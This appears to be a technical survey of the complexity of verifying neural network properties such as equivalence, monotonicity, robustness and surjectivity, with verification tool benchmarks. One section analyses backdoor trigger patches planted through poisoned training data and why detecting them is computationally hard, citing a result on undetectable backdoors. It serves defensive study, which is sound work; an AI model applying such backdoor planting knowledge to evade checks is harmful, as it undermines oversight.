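For the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 with x₃ = 0, the layer computes

max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂), max(0, −x₁).

The inputs (−2, −1) and (−2, −1.5) both give (0, 0, 2), so the layer is not injective. Adding the three reverse arrows makes it injective, because the outputs then determine every difference and its sign.

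### Inversion resistance

An engineer may want to know whether publishing a model's output, such as a confidence score, would give away the input. In Wurm's inversion-resistance problem, the answer is "yes" if all permitted inputs with outputs in a region B lie within δ of one another. Despite the problem's name, then, the answer that protects privacy is "no".

Take the network x₁ + x₂ with both inputs between 0 and 1. If the output is at least 1.9, both inputs must be at least 0.9, so each is known to within 0.1. An output of 1 narrows down the inputs much less, since both (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce it.

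The section on certificates explained why this problem is in coNP. To show that it is also coNP-hard, Wurm adds an unused input t between 0 and 1 to a network N and sets δ = ½. If N maps some permitted x into B, the new network maps both (x, 0) and (x, 1) into B. These inputs are 1 apart, which is more than δ, so the answer is "no". If N maps no permitted x into B, there are no inputs to compare and the answer is "yes". The answer is therefore "no" exactly when N can reach B, and deciding whether it can is NP-complete.

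In this proof, every "yes" comes from an output region that no input reaches, and such a region raises no privacy concern. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is still hard when some input is known to reach B. It is, because we can add a spike to the violation gadget G:

G(x) + max(0, 1 − Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½|).

Let B contain all outputs of at least 1, and let δ = ¼. The all-½ input always reaches B. If the formula is unsatisfiable, G is zero everywhere and no other input reaches B. If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment also reaches B, and it is ½ away from the all-½ input.

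The property covers only the worst case. A "no" means that some pair of distant inputs fits the published region, but most inputs that occur in practice might still be easy to reconstruct.

### Surjectivity

A network is surjective if it can produce every output:

for all y there is an x with N(x) = y.

This puts surjectivity in Π₂ᵖ. With a single output, the quantifier alternation is unnecessary, and surjectivity is in NP at every depth. The network is continuous, so if it outputs two values, it also outputs every value between them. It is therefore surjective exactly when its output is unbounded above and below. Since there are finitely many activation regions, the output must then be unbounded above on some region and unbounded below on some region. Two activation patterns certify this, and linear programming can check them.

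Froese and colleagues prove that deciding surjectivity is NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer. They first drop the biases, which make no difference far from the origin. Multiplying the input by a positive number then multiplies the output by the same number, so the network is surjective exactly when it takes both a positive and a negative value. It is easy to find one of the two or detect that the network is zero everywhere. Finding the other is as hard as finding a split of positive weight in a graph. For example, the three-vertex network φ from the previous section is surjective because it takes the values 1 and −5. If the weight of its first edge were 1 instead of 3, the network would never be positive, so it would not be surjective.

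For deep networks with one input, surjectivity is easier to verify than output bounds. It depends only on the network's slope at each end of the number line, which one can compute in polynomial time, whereas bounding the output is coNP-hard. Froese and colleagues show in their paper on parameterized hardness that surjectivity becomes NP-hard with two inputs and unlimited depth.

With two or more outputs, the complexity is open. The argument about limits no longer works, because each output can be unbounded in both directions even when the network cannot produce most combinations of values. For example, a network with outputs (x, x) reaches only pairs of equal numbers. In 2024 Froese and colleagues believed this case might be Π₂ᵖ-complete. A proof would have to use some of the target points y to represent truth assignments while keeping every other target reachable whatever the formula, including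 points arbitrarily far away, because surjectivity requires the network to reach every point.

### Patches that force one class

An attacker who supplies training data can plant a backdoor, so that a network works normally until a trigger appears in the input. The usual trigger is a small patch of fixed pixel values, which forces a class chosen by the attacker whatever the rest of the image shows. Wurm's trigger problem specifies the position of the patch, a finite list of allowed pixel values and a target class, and poses the question:

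is there a patch such that for all x in A, the class of x with the patch inserted is the target class?

(The definition does not require the network to behave normally without the patch, so a network that always chooses the target class also counts.)

The problem is in Σ₂ᵖ because a patch has a short description, and checking a given patch is ordinary input-output verification. To prove hardness, Wurm reduces from the problem of deciding, for a 3-CNF formula over two groups of variables, u and v, whether some setting of u makes the formula false for every setting of v. This is the standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem from the first section, stated for the negated formula.

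Let M be the formula's CNF network and m its number of clauses. The classifier has the outputs

M(x) and m − ½.

The patch covers the inputs for u, its allowed values are 0 and 1, and the target is class 2.

- If some setting of u leaves the formula unsatisfiable, use that setting as the patch. M is then at most m − 1 for every real value of the other inputs, because M is never larger than at the 0/1 input obtained by rounding. Every input with the patch is in class 2.
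- If every setting of u can be completed to a satisfying assignment, then for each patch there is an input with M = m. That input is in class 1, so no patch forces class 2.

A small example, again with two literals per clause, is (a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b), where the patch covers a and the second output is 1.5. If a = 0, one clause fails whatever b is, so M never exceeds 1 and the patch forces class 2. If a = 1, both clauses hold, so M is 2 and the class is 1.

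### Why robustness checks are not enough

A complete verifier can test one patch with one query, but there are 256⁹ (about 5 × 10²¹) possible patches of 3 by 3 pixels with 256 grey levels. Perhaps a manageable number of queries would be enough if an algorithm chose each one based on the previous answers.

Such an algorithm would put the trigger problem in P^NP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine that answers NP questions instantly. (A subroutine for coNP questions works equally well, since one can reverse its answers.) Because the trigger problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, all of Σ₂ᵖ would then be in P^NP. P^NP contains the complement of every problem in it, so Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ would be equal and the polynomial hierarchy would have no further levels. Most complexity theorists think this is false. If they are right, no method that makes polynomially many robustness checks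 can correctly decide for every network whether a trigger exists.

The difficulty comes from the number of candidate patches. If the patch is one pixel with 256 grey levels, 256 counterexamples, one for each level, are enough to prove that no trigger exists, so the problem is in coNP. The same holds for any other fixed number of pixels if the instance lists the allowed values.

Wurm points out that existing detection methods such as Neural Cleanse search heuristically through candidate triggers and test each one, which matches the structure of the problem. The theorem does not imply that backdoors planted in practice are hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues came closer to showing this in 2022 with a separate cryptographic result, which neither implies the theorem nor follows from it. They showed how to plant a backdoor that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can detect.

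### Patches with real values

Many methods for reconstructing triggers use gradients, so they let pixel values vary continuously. The reduction above no longer works if the patch can contain any real number, because the value ½ makes both a literal and its negation false in the CNF network, which no truth assignment can do. Wurm compares this to abstaining on a variable.

For example, setting b to the opposite of a satisfies (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b) for either value of a, so no 0/1 patch on a forces class 2.

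| Patch a | Best input for b | Largest M | Forces class 2 (M below 1.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | no |
| ½ | 0 or 1 | 1 | yes |

With a = ½, only b can make a clause true, and it cannot satisfy both clauses. The network therefore has a real-valued trigger but no 0/1 trigger. Wurm suggests that this may help explain why gradient-based methods sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted, but the example is a network built from a formula, so the explanation is a conjecture about real detectors.

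Real-valued patches leave the upper bound at Σ₂ᵖ, and Wurm lists hardness as an open problem. A proof has to make such intermediate values useless to the attacker. A penalty similar to the term T in the section on exact equivalence does this. Add to the first output

P = 4m² · (the sum, over the patch inputs, of the distance to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer).

Class 2 now wins only if M + P is below m − ½.

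- If some patch value is at least 1/(4m) away from both 0 and 1, P is at least m, so the patch does not force class 2.
- Otherwise, rounding the patch gives a setting of u. If some v completes it to a satisfying assignment, every clause has a literal with value above 1 − 1/(2m). M is then above m − ½, so the patch again fails.
- If some setting of u leaves the formula unsatisfiable, the exact 0/1 patch has P = 0 and M at most m − 1, so it forces class 2.

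A real-valued trigger therefore exists exactly when the required setting of u does, and the problem is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete for real-valued patches. In the example, m is 2, so the patch ½ adds a penalty of 8 and no longer works. Bournez and colleagues use a related idea for networks with a single input. They compute an error that is zero only near valid encodings, but apply the idea only to problems without alternation.

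### Is every input vulnerable?

Adversarial evaluations sometimes find a successful attack on every image tested. The corresponding property of the whole domain, universal vulnerability, is

for all x in A there is an x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε in a different class.

Universal vulnerability is a much stronger condition than a failure of global robustness, which requires only one pair of inputs. The earlier classifier with outputs 10x and 10 − 10x is not globally robust, but with ε = 0.1 no attack succeeds on inputs below 0.4 or above 0.6, so it is not universally vulnerable.

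The definition gives an upper bound of Π₂ᵖ, and Wurm leaves hardness open. Hardness has a short proof for 0/1 inputs when the attacker may change only certain features. (Bassan and colleagues call those features a global contrastive reason if changing them can always change the class.) Given a formula with variables u and v, we add a feature t and let the classifier output 1 exactly when the formula is true and t is 1. If the attacker can change v and t but not u, every input has an attack exactly when, for every value of u, some value of v satisfies the formula, and deciding this is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

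Marro and Lombardi prove a related result for a defence that tests each incoming input for robustness. To fool it, an attacker must find a misclassified input that is itself robust, and this search is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. They assume fixed-precision inputs, which let a ReLU network switch from 0 to 1 between neighbouring inputs.

Real-valued inputs create two difficulties. First, an input whose u-values encode no truth assignment might be robust, which would make the answer "no" for the wrong reason. The penalty P prevents this. Second, the attacker can change u slightly. Placing the two values for each u-variable far apart deals with this.

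Let k be the number of u-variables. Each u-input ranges from 0 to L = 16m²kε, and every v-input and an extra input t are fixed at 0 in the permitted inputs. An attack can move each input by up to ε. The network divides the u-inputs by L and stretches the range from −ε to ε for each v-input to the range from 0 to 1. With M and P computed from these rescaled values, its outputs are

M + P − W·max(0, 1 − t/ε) and m − ½,

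where W is at least as large as M + P can be on permitted inputs. Every permitted input has t = 0 and is therefore in class 2. Moving t to ε removes the term with W, and class 1 then wins if M + P is above m − ½.

If every u has a v that satisfies the formula, an attack always exists. When the u-values are far from 0 and 1, the penalty alone is enough for the attack to succeed. Otherwise the attacker chooses the v that satisfies the formula. If some u has no such v, the input that encodes that u is robust, because changing it by ε leaves M at most m − 1 and P at most ¼, which together fall short of m − ½. Universal vulnerability is therefore Π₂ᵖ-complete.

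### Do two populations produce the same outputs?

Someone who sees only a model's output may try to infer a private attribute, or whether a person's data was in the training set. Wurm's relaxed version of non-interference, mentioned in the section on fairness, is meant to prevent this. Called output indistinguishability, it requires for two populations A₁ and A₂ that

for all x in A₁ there is an x′ in A₂ with N(x) and N(x′) at most δ apart,

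and the same with A₁ and A₂ exchanged.

Wurm describes this as a strong guarantee against anyone trying to tell the populations apart, but it compares only which outputs are possible, not how often they occur. The lender in the fairness section gives both groups approval probabilities from 0 to 1, so the two sets of outputs are identical. But the second group's approval rate is lower, so a low probability is evidence that an applicant belongs to that group.

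The upper bound is again Π₂ᵖ. As with surjectivity, networks with one output are easier. If A₁ and A₂ are polyhedra, each population's outputs form an interval, and it is enough to compare the endpoints of the two intervals. Binary search finds these endpoints with polynomially many verification queries, so this case is in P^NP.

For several outputs, Wurm conjectures that the problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete and names the same obstacle as for patches, that the "there is" ranges over real numbers. The penalty overcomes it here too. Let the u-inputs range from 0 to 1, let r range from 0 to m, and let s be 0 in population A₁ and 1 in population A₂. With L = 8m²k, the network outputs L·uᵢ for every u-input and, as its last output,

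min(r, M + P + m(1 − s)).

The last output of A₁ is r, so every combination of u and r occurs. The last output of A₂ is at most M + P. Every output of A₂ is therefore also an output of A₁, so only the other direction needs checking, with δ = ½.

If every u has a v that satisfies the formula, M + P can exceed m − ½ for every real u, so A₂ comes within ½ of every output of A₁. If some u has no such v, no member of A₂ is within ½ of the output of A₁ with this u and r = m. Matching the first k outputs to within ½ requires nearly the same u-values. M is then at most m − 1 and P at most ¼, so the last output is more than ½ too low. This proves the conjecture for networks whose number of outputs can grow with the formula, but not for networks with a fixed number of outputs, such as two.

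## How does the answer change with the activation function, the arithmetic or the kind of model?

The results so far assume ReLU nodes, exact arithmetic, fixed weights and a feedforward network. Equivalence, monotonicity and global robustness are easy to check for networks without activation functions and undecidable for recurrent networks. In several settings between these extremes, exact equivalence is easier to check than the other two.

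### Networks without activation functions

If every node outputs its weighted sum, the network computes Wx + b, and composing the layers gives W and b in polynomial time. Two such networks are equivalent on all real inputs if they have the same W and b. A network is monotone in xᵢ if column i of W has no negative entry. It is ε-δ robust in the maximum norm if the absolute values in each row of W add up to at most δ/ε. If the inputs are restricted to a polyhedron, linear programming can decide all three properties, so all three problems are in P.

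Without activation functions, the difficulty of checking global robustness depends on the norms. It is coNP-complete if we measure input changes in the maximum norm and output changes in the sum norm. To see why, take a graph and build a network with one input xᵢ per vertex and one output xᵢ − xⱼ per edge. If each input xᵢ changes by dᵢ, between −ε and ε, the total output change is the sum of |dᵢ − dⱼ| over all edges. This sum is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a point where every dᵢ is ε or −ε. These two values split the vertices into two groups, and each edge between the groups contributes 2ε, while the other edges contribute nothing. In a triangle, at most two edges can join the groups, so the largest change is 4ε. In general, finding the largest possible number of such edges is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

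### Polynomial activations

The class ∀ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. These problems are the complements of those in ∃ℝ. ∀ℝ contains coNP, and many researchers expect it to be larger than coNP.

Wurm's 2026 paper extends the hardness proofs for equivalence and monotonicity to show ∀ℝ-hardness for other activation functions, provided that reachability is ∃ℝ-hard for them and that their networks can form a violation gadget. The paper includes every non-linear polynomial among these functions. But networks with polynomial activations cannot form the gadget, because it must stay between 0 and 1 without being constant, and a polynomial that is bounded on all real inputs is constant.

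Equivalence is much easier for networks whose nodes all compute z². Both networks compute polynomials, and two different polynomials disagree at almost every point, so comparing them at a few random points is enough. Doing the arithmetic modulo a random prime keeps the numbers short. This test takes polynomial time and has a small chance of wrongly accepting two different networks. If the problem were ∀ℝ-hard, such randomised algorithms could solve every problem in coNP, which few researchers expect.

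Monotonicity and global robustness are ∀ℝ-complete for the same networks. The proof starts from a problem that Wurm also uses, which is to decide whether a set of equations of the forms a + b = c and a·b = 1 has a solution with every variable between ½ and 2. This problem is ∃ℝ-complete. Its solutions can be irrational. For example, the equations a + a = b and a·b = 1 force a = 1/√2.

Squaring nodes can multiply, because uv = ((u + v)² − u² − v²)/2. They can therefore compute E(x), the sum of the squared errors in all the equations, which is 0 exactly at a solution. If there is no solution, a known bound on polynomials guarantees that E is at least τ = 2^(−2^L) everywhere in the box, for some L of polynomial size. Squaring ½ repeatedly produces τ in L layers. Now add an input t between 0 and 1 and let the network output

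t·(E(x) − τ).

If the equations have no solution, the network's output never decreases as t increases. At a solution, the output's slope in t is −τ, so the network is monotone in t exactly when the equations have no solution.

For global robustness, let C be a whole number that E never exceeds on the box, and let the network output t·(C − E(x) + τ). If there is no solution, all outputs lie between 0 and C. If there is one, moving t from 0 to 1 at that solution changes the output by C + τ. The network is therefore robust for ε = 1 and δ = C exactly when there is no solution.

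Equivalence is also ∀ℝ-complete for networks that may contain both squaring and ReLU nodes. The network max(0, τ − E(x)) is zero on the whole box exactly when the equations have no solution, so it is the gadget that Wurm's condition requires.

### Sigmoid activations and Tarski's problem

No one knows whether any algorithm can verify every network that uses a sigmoid function such as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether a statement about the real numbers is true when the statement uses only addition, multiplication, order and quantifiers. His exponential function problem, open since the 1950s, is whether such an algorithm exists when statements may also contain eˣ.

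Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that verification is decidable for networks with sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU nodes exactly when Tarski's problem has a positive answer. (NLReLU computes ln(max(0, z) + 1).) One direction writes each node as a formula with eˣ. The other has to recover logarithms from the nodes, which for x between 0 and 1 uses the identity

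ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x),

where σ is the sigmoid. At x = 0.5 the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693. Logarithms then give multiplication, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b.

A positive answer to Tarski's problem would make equivalence, monotonicity and global robustness decidable for these networks. The converse has not been proved for these three properties, because the theorem concerns more general conditions on the nodes. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that the answer is positive if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. *Verisig* (2018) gives a decision procedure for reachability in networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid nodes, under mild assumptions and without relying on such a conjecture.

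A program can always find a violation of any of the three properties if one exists. A violation is a strict inequality between outputs, such as N(x) > N(x′), and the networks are continuous, so some pair of rational inputs also violates the property. The program can try all rational pairs with increasing numerical precision until it finds one, but it will never stop if the property holds.

Exact equivalence is again easy with one hidden layer. Tanh nodes merge if their incoming weights and biases are equal or opposite, as described in the section on smaller networks. Sussmann proved in 1992 that the remaining nodes cannot cancel one another, so two networks are equivalent exactly when merging the nodes of the network that computes their difference leaves nothing. The same test works for the sigmoid, which is a rescaled tanh.

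Allowing a tolerance makes verification decidable at any depth. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study a version of reachability where the answer must be "yes" if some output comes within δ of the target and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away, with either answer acceptable in between. They prove this problem NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and many other activations, even with six nodes per layer. The NP upper bound also applies to checking whether two networks differ on a bounded domain, because an input rounded to polynomially many digits, together with approximate outputs, is enough to prove a difference of more than 2δ.

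### Finite-precision arithmetic

Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits and round after each operation. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) classify the complexity of reachability for ReLU networks under such arithmetic. The complexity depends on how the problem states the number format and which conditions it allows on inputs and outputs.

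| Network and number format | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already stored in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, fixed-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, floating-point with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

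PSPACE contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of at most exponential length that can be checked in exponential time. Bit-vector conditions can refer to single bits. For example, they can require two numbers to have the same bits wherever a third has a 1.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) had already shown PSPACE-hardness. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to bit-vector conditions, whereas many readers had attributed it to quantisation itself. Their table shows that the jump also requires the number format to be stated separately from the weights. A width of one million bits takes only seven digits to write down, so the numbers can be exponentially longer than the problem's description. A network can output 2x, which shifts the bits of x by one place, and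 a bit-vector condition can compare the shifted bits with the original ones. One long number can then record a long computation, bit by bit. The upper bound uses an automaton that reads the numbers one bit at a time and stores only the carries, the activation pattern and some rounding information.

The proof of the NP upper bound for linear conditions seems to have a gap when the format is that wide. It uses a theorem about exact linear programs to limit the length of a solution, but rounding can change whether a solution exists. For example, if numbers are rounded to multiples of 1/16, ⅓ becomes 5/16, and 3 × 5/16 = 15/16, so x = ⅓ no longer satisfies 3x ≥ 1. The gap does not matter at ordinary widths such as 8 or 32 bits, because the input itself is short enough to serve as the certificate.

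The same certificate puts equivalence, monotonicity and global robustness in coNP at ordinary widths. They are also coNP-hard if the format can represent ½ and whole numbers up to a small multiple of the number of clauses, because the CNF network and the gadget G then still work on inputs between 0 and 1. With one hidden layer, finite precision even makes exact equivalence harder, because it becomes coNP-complete when inputs can only be 0 or 1, as the section on exact equivalence showed.

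Alsmann and colleagues do not compare a quantised network with its original, but a small change to G settles the complexity. Let the original compute

64·max(0, G(x)/64),

which equals G(x). If the format has steps of 1/16, the weight 1/64 rounds to 0 and the quantised network always outputs 0. It therefore stays within ½ of the original on all representable inputs exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Checking a network against its own quantised version is coNP-complete, since an input on which they differ is again a short certificate.

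Two networks proved equivalent over the real numbers may still give different outputs on a computer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, while 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218. Reordering a layer's nodes can therefore change the output, because the next layer may add the same numbers in a different order. Monotonicity from non-negative weights is safer, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. It can still fail if large values wrap around, as when 127 + 1 becomes −128 in signed 8-bit arithmetic.

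### Uncertain weights

Memory faults and analog hardware can change a network's weights. Wurm (2026) gives each weight an interval and considers whether some choice of weights within these intervals and some permitted input lead to an unsafe output. Without activation functions, this problem is in P for fixed weights but ∃ℝ-complete for uncertain ones. It remains ∃ℝ-complete when the intervals shrink like any fixed inverse power of the number of weights, so tighter manufacturing tolerances do not remove the difficulty.

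The proof uses the same equations as above. The network's only input is fixed at 1, so connections with uncertain weights a and b give two nodes the values a and b. To encode a·b = 1, the proof uses a third uncertain weight q on two connections, one from the input and one from the node with value a. These connections produce q and q·a, and the output conditions require q = b and q·a = 1. If a = 0.8, for example, q and b must both be 1.25. Sums need only a linear condition on the outputs.

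The construction requires two connections to share one stored weight, as in convolutional layers. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is as hard when every connection has its own weight, or when only one weight is uncertain. For ReLU networks, checking that no permitted fault can cause an unsafe output is ∀ℝ-complete. If each weight has only finitely many possible values, as with bit flips, a certificate can list the faulty weights, so the check is in coNP.

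Wurm's theorem concerns the outputs of one network, but its construction can also be used to show how hard it is to choose weights that make a network equivalent to a given one. An engineer faces this problem when tuning an analog chip, within its tolerances, to compute a given function. Let the network output q − b and q·a for each product equation and a + b − c for each sum equation. Without biases, all outputs are proportional to the input. The weights solve the equations exactly when the network is equivalent to one that outputs the input itself for each q·a and 0 for the rest. Deciding whether suitable weights exist is therefore ∃ℝ-complete, even without activation functions.

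Without activation functions, it is much easier to check that every permitted choice of weights gives the same function. The output is a polynomial in the weights and inputs, so the test with random points works again. But checking that every choice gives a monotone network, or that every choice gives a globally robust one, is coNP-hard by the maximum cut argument.

Adding small random noise to all of a network's weights before verification does not make the problem easy either. Wurm reports a 2026 result by Soltanalian that no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on such networks unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

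### Binarised networks, trees and tree ensembles

In a binarised network, inputs and node values are −1 or 1. We assume that weights are −1, 0 or 1, thresholds are whole numbers, and each node outputs the sign of its sum. For a clause with literal values l₁, l₂ and l₃, the node sign(l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + 2) is 1 exactly when some literal is true. An output node can then test whether all clauses hold and an extra input t is −1.

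If the formula is unsatisfiable, this network always outputs −1. If the formula is satisfiable, the network differs from one that always outputs −1, and raising t from −1 to 1 at a satisfying assignment lowers its output. Checking equivalence, monotonicity or robustness to one flipped input is therefore coNP-complete, even with one hidden layer.

All three properties are in P for single decision trees. If each test is a linear inequality and each leaf gives a fixed number, the leaf-by-leaf comparison from the section on fairness works too, with a linear program for each pair of leaves. For equivalence, the two leaves come from different trees.

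Ensembles such as boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees. If each test compares one feature with a threshold, checking whether two such ensembles are exactly equivalent is in P, even though the thresholds can divide the input space into exponentially many cells. The difference D between the two ensembles' scores is constant on each cell, so the sum of D² over all cells is 0 exactly when the ensembles are equivalent. Multiplying out the squares turns this into a sum over pairs of leaves. Each pair contributes the product of its two leaf values, multiplied by the number of cells the leaves share, which is easy to compute feature by feature.

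For example, suppose the first model is the constant 1 and the second is the sum of two trees, one that outputs 1 for x > ½ and one that outputs 1 for x ≤ ½. Over the two cells, the squares of the three terms contribute 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the mixed products contribute −2 − 2 = −4. The total is 0, so the scores are equal.

Deciding whether a tree ensemble's score is monotone is coNP-complete. The reduction uses a small tree for each of a formula's m clauses, which outputs −1 if t > ½ and the clause is satisfied, and 0 otherwise. Another tree outputs m − ½ if t > ½. Raising t past ½ changes the score by m − ½ minus the number of satisfied clauses, which is negative only at a satisfying assignment. Without the last tree, the score can change by m if the formula is satisfiable and by at most m − 1 otherwise, so global robustness is also coNP-complete. Deciding whether two ensembles always make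 the same decision is coNP-complete for the same reason, as it is for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly, feeding its state back in each time. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm study ReLU networks with four nodes per layer and no input after the initial state. Deciding whether such a network reaches a target region within T steps is NP-complete if T is written in unary and NEXP-complete if T is written in binary. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable.

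Their networks can simulate any Turing machine, with the tape stored in the digits of the state. We can add an output that is 1 when the machine is in its halting state and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network can compute this output because the codes for different machine states are separated by gaps. The machine never halts if and only if this network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0, so equivalence is undecidable. Global robustness and monotonicity are also undecidable. To show this, we replace the output with the smaller of itself and t for global robustness, or the smaller of itself and 1 − t for monotonicity, where t is an extra state value that never changes.

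*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that reachability is undecidable even when the ReLU controller has one hidden layer and integer weights and the system starts from a single state. The problem becomes decidable if the number of steps is limited to T, because T copies of the layers form an ordinary feedforward network. Finite precision also makes it decidable, because the network then has finitely many states. At ordinary bit widths, equivalence of two recurrent networks is PSPACE-complete, because polynomial memory is enough to search for a difference between them and such networks can simulate any machine with polynomial memory.

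Graph neural networks take graphs of any size as input. Isac and colleagues report that verification is undecidable for some of these models. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) proves that verification is PSPACE-complete for graph neural networks that use fixed-width arithmetic.

All three properties are at least coNP-hard for transformers with a fixed number of tokens, real-valued embeddings, softmax attention, ReLU feedforward layers and no normalisation, because setting the attention weights that pass on information to zero leaves a ReLU network. Softmax uses the exponential function, so the properties are decidable if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. These results do not cover language models that accept texts of any length.

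In the table below, distances use the maximum norm, and "unknown" marks cases that none of these results settles.

| Setting | Equivalence | Monotonicity | Global ε-δ robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activation function | P | P | P |
| ReLU | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Squaring nodes only | randomised polynomial time | ∀ℝ-complete | ∀ℝ-complete |
| ReLU and squaring nodes | ∀ℝ-complete | ∀ℝ-complete | ∀ℝ-complete |
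| Tanh, one hidden layer | P | unknown | unknown |
| Sigmoid, tanh, NLReLU and ReLU nodes | coNP-hard, decidability unknown | coNP-hard, decidability unknown | coNP-hard, decidability unknown |
| ReLU, finite precision at ordinary widths | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| No activation function, every choice of uncertain weights | randomised polynomial time | coNP-hard, in ∀ℝ | coNP-hard, in ∀ℝ |
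| Binarised network | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Single decision tree | P | P | P |
| Sum of trees with one-feature tests | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Recurrent ReLU network, no step limit | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Transformer with a fixed number of tokens | coNP-hard, decidability unknown | coNP-hard, decidability unknown | coNP-hard, decidability unknown |

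## How far do verifiers get in practice, and what do weaker guarantees offer?

Until recently, the leading tool for confidence-based global robustness had only been tested on networks with up to 15 ReLU nodes. A 2026 tool has verified a network with 500 nodes over its entire input domain. Another tool has solved problems on networks with thousands of nodes, but only in small regions of the input space. Weaker guarantees can take much less computation. They bound how often a network fails, or how far it is from a correct one, but cannot rule out a rare failure.

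### The verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, mostly tests properties of a single run of a network. Its 2026 benchmarks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some properties for that classifier allowed only one pixel to change.

The original version of the competition's input format, VNN-LIB, could not describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2.0 can. Two of the new benchmarks, "isomorphic" and "monotonic", are available only in this version. Both use ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each benchmark has 50 problems, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds, and six of the 13 tools entered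 both. Fewer than half of the participants voted to put these benchmarks in the main track, so the organisers scored them in a separate one.

None of the 30 benchmarks concerns fairness, although one entrant, NNV, now supports fairness checks. Work on global robustness is the closest guide to how well individual fairness checks might scale.

Some tools in the competition report a property as proved without a sound argument. SobolBox, for example, searches for the extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes the resulting "proofs" as high-confidence but unsound.

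### Why separate bounds are too loose

A general-purpose verifier can check a relational property on the product network. Most such verifiers work forward through the layers and compute a range of possible values for each node. When a node's input sum could be either positive or negative, they replace its ReLU with a linear approximation. In a product network, each copy has its own approximation errors, and these do not cancel when the verifier subtracts one output from the other.

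Differential verification also computes a range for the difference between each pair of corresponding nodes. If y and y′ are the values of one such pair, and w and w′ are their outgoing weights, then

w·y − w′·y′ = w·(y − y′) + (w − w′)·y′.

The first term carries the existing difference forward, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. A ReLU node never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign.

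Suppose compression changes a node in a network from max(0, x₁ − x₂) to max(0, 0.9x₁ − x₂), and its outgoing weight from 2 to 1.9. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1.

| Difference between the networks | From separate ranges | From differential verification |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | −1.9 to 2 | 0 to 0.1 |
| After the ReLU | −0.9 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| After the outgoing weights | −1.71 to 2 | 0 to 0.29 |

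The right-hand column is exact. For example, the input (1, 0) gives 2·1 − 1.9·0.9 = 0.29.

Recording that both networks receive the same input helps only partly. With a standard linear approximation of each node, the range after the ReLU is still about −0.5 to 0.57, because the two approximation errors are independent.

### Results for equivalence

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, combines differential verification with zonotopes, which represent each value as an affine function of the inputs and some error terms. If the final range is too wide to prove the property, VeryDiff splits the input region in half and checks each part. It may never reach an answer, because it splits only the inputs and never fixes the state of a node.

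The main comparison was with α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose verifier that later won the 2026 competition. In each test, the second network was a pruned, sometimes retrained, version of the first.

| Networks and property | Proofs by VeryDiff | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, ε-equivalence | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Handwritten digits, ε-equivalence | 352 | 175 | 517 |
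| Particle jets, δ-Top-1 equivalence | 77 | 18 | 325 |

The speed-ups cover only problems that both tools solved, so the figure for particle jets is based on at most 18 problems. Teuber and colleagues warn that the figure for digits may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on those problems refining the bounds of individual nodes. The numbers of proofs do not have this problem.

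Specialised tools without differential verification did much worse. NNEquiv proved 37 of the ACAS Xu problems and none of the digit problems. VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many ε-equivalence problems on the digit networks with differential verification as without it. But α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples. It found 110 on the digit networks, while VeryDiff found 62.

For the particle-jet networks, a guarantee covers more inputs when its confidence threshold δ is lower. α,β-CROWN proved a guarantee for only ten of the pruned networks, and its threshold was never lower than VeryDiff's. For three of these networks, both tools succeeded only at δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which excludes almost every input.

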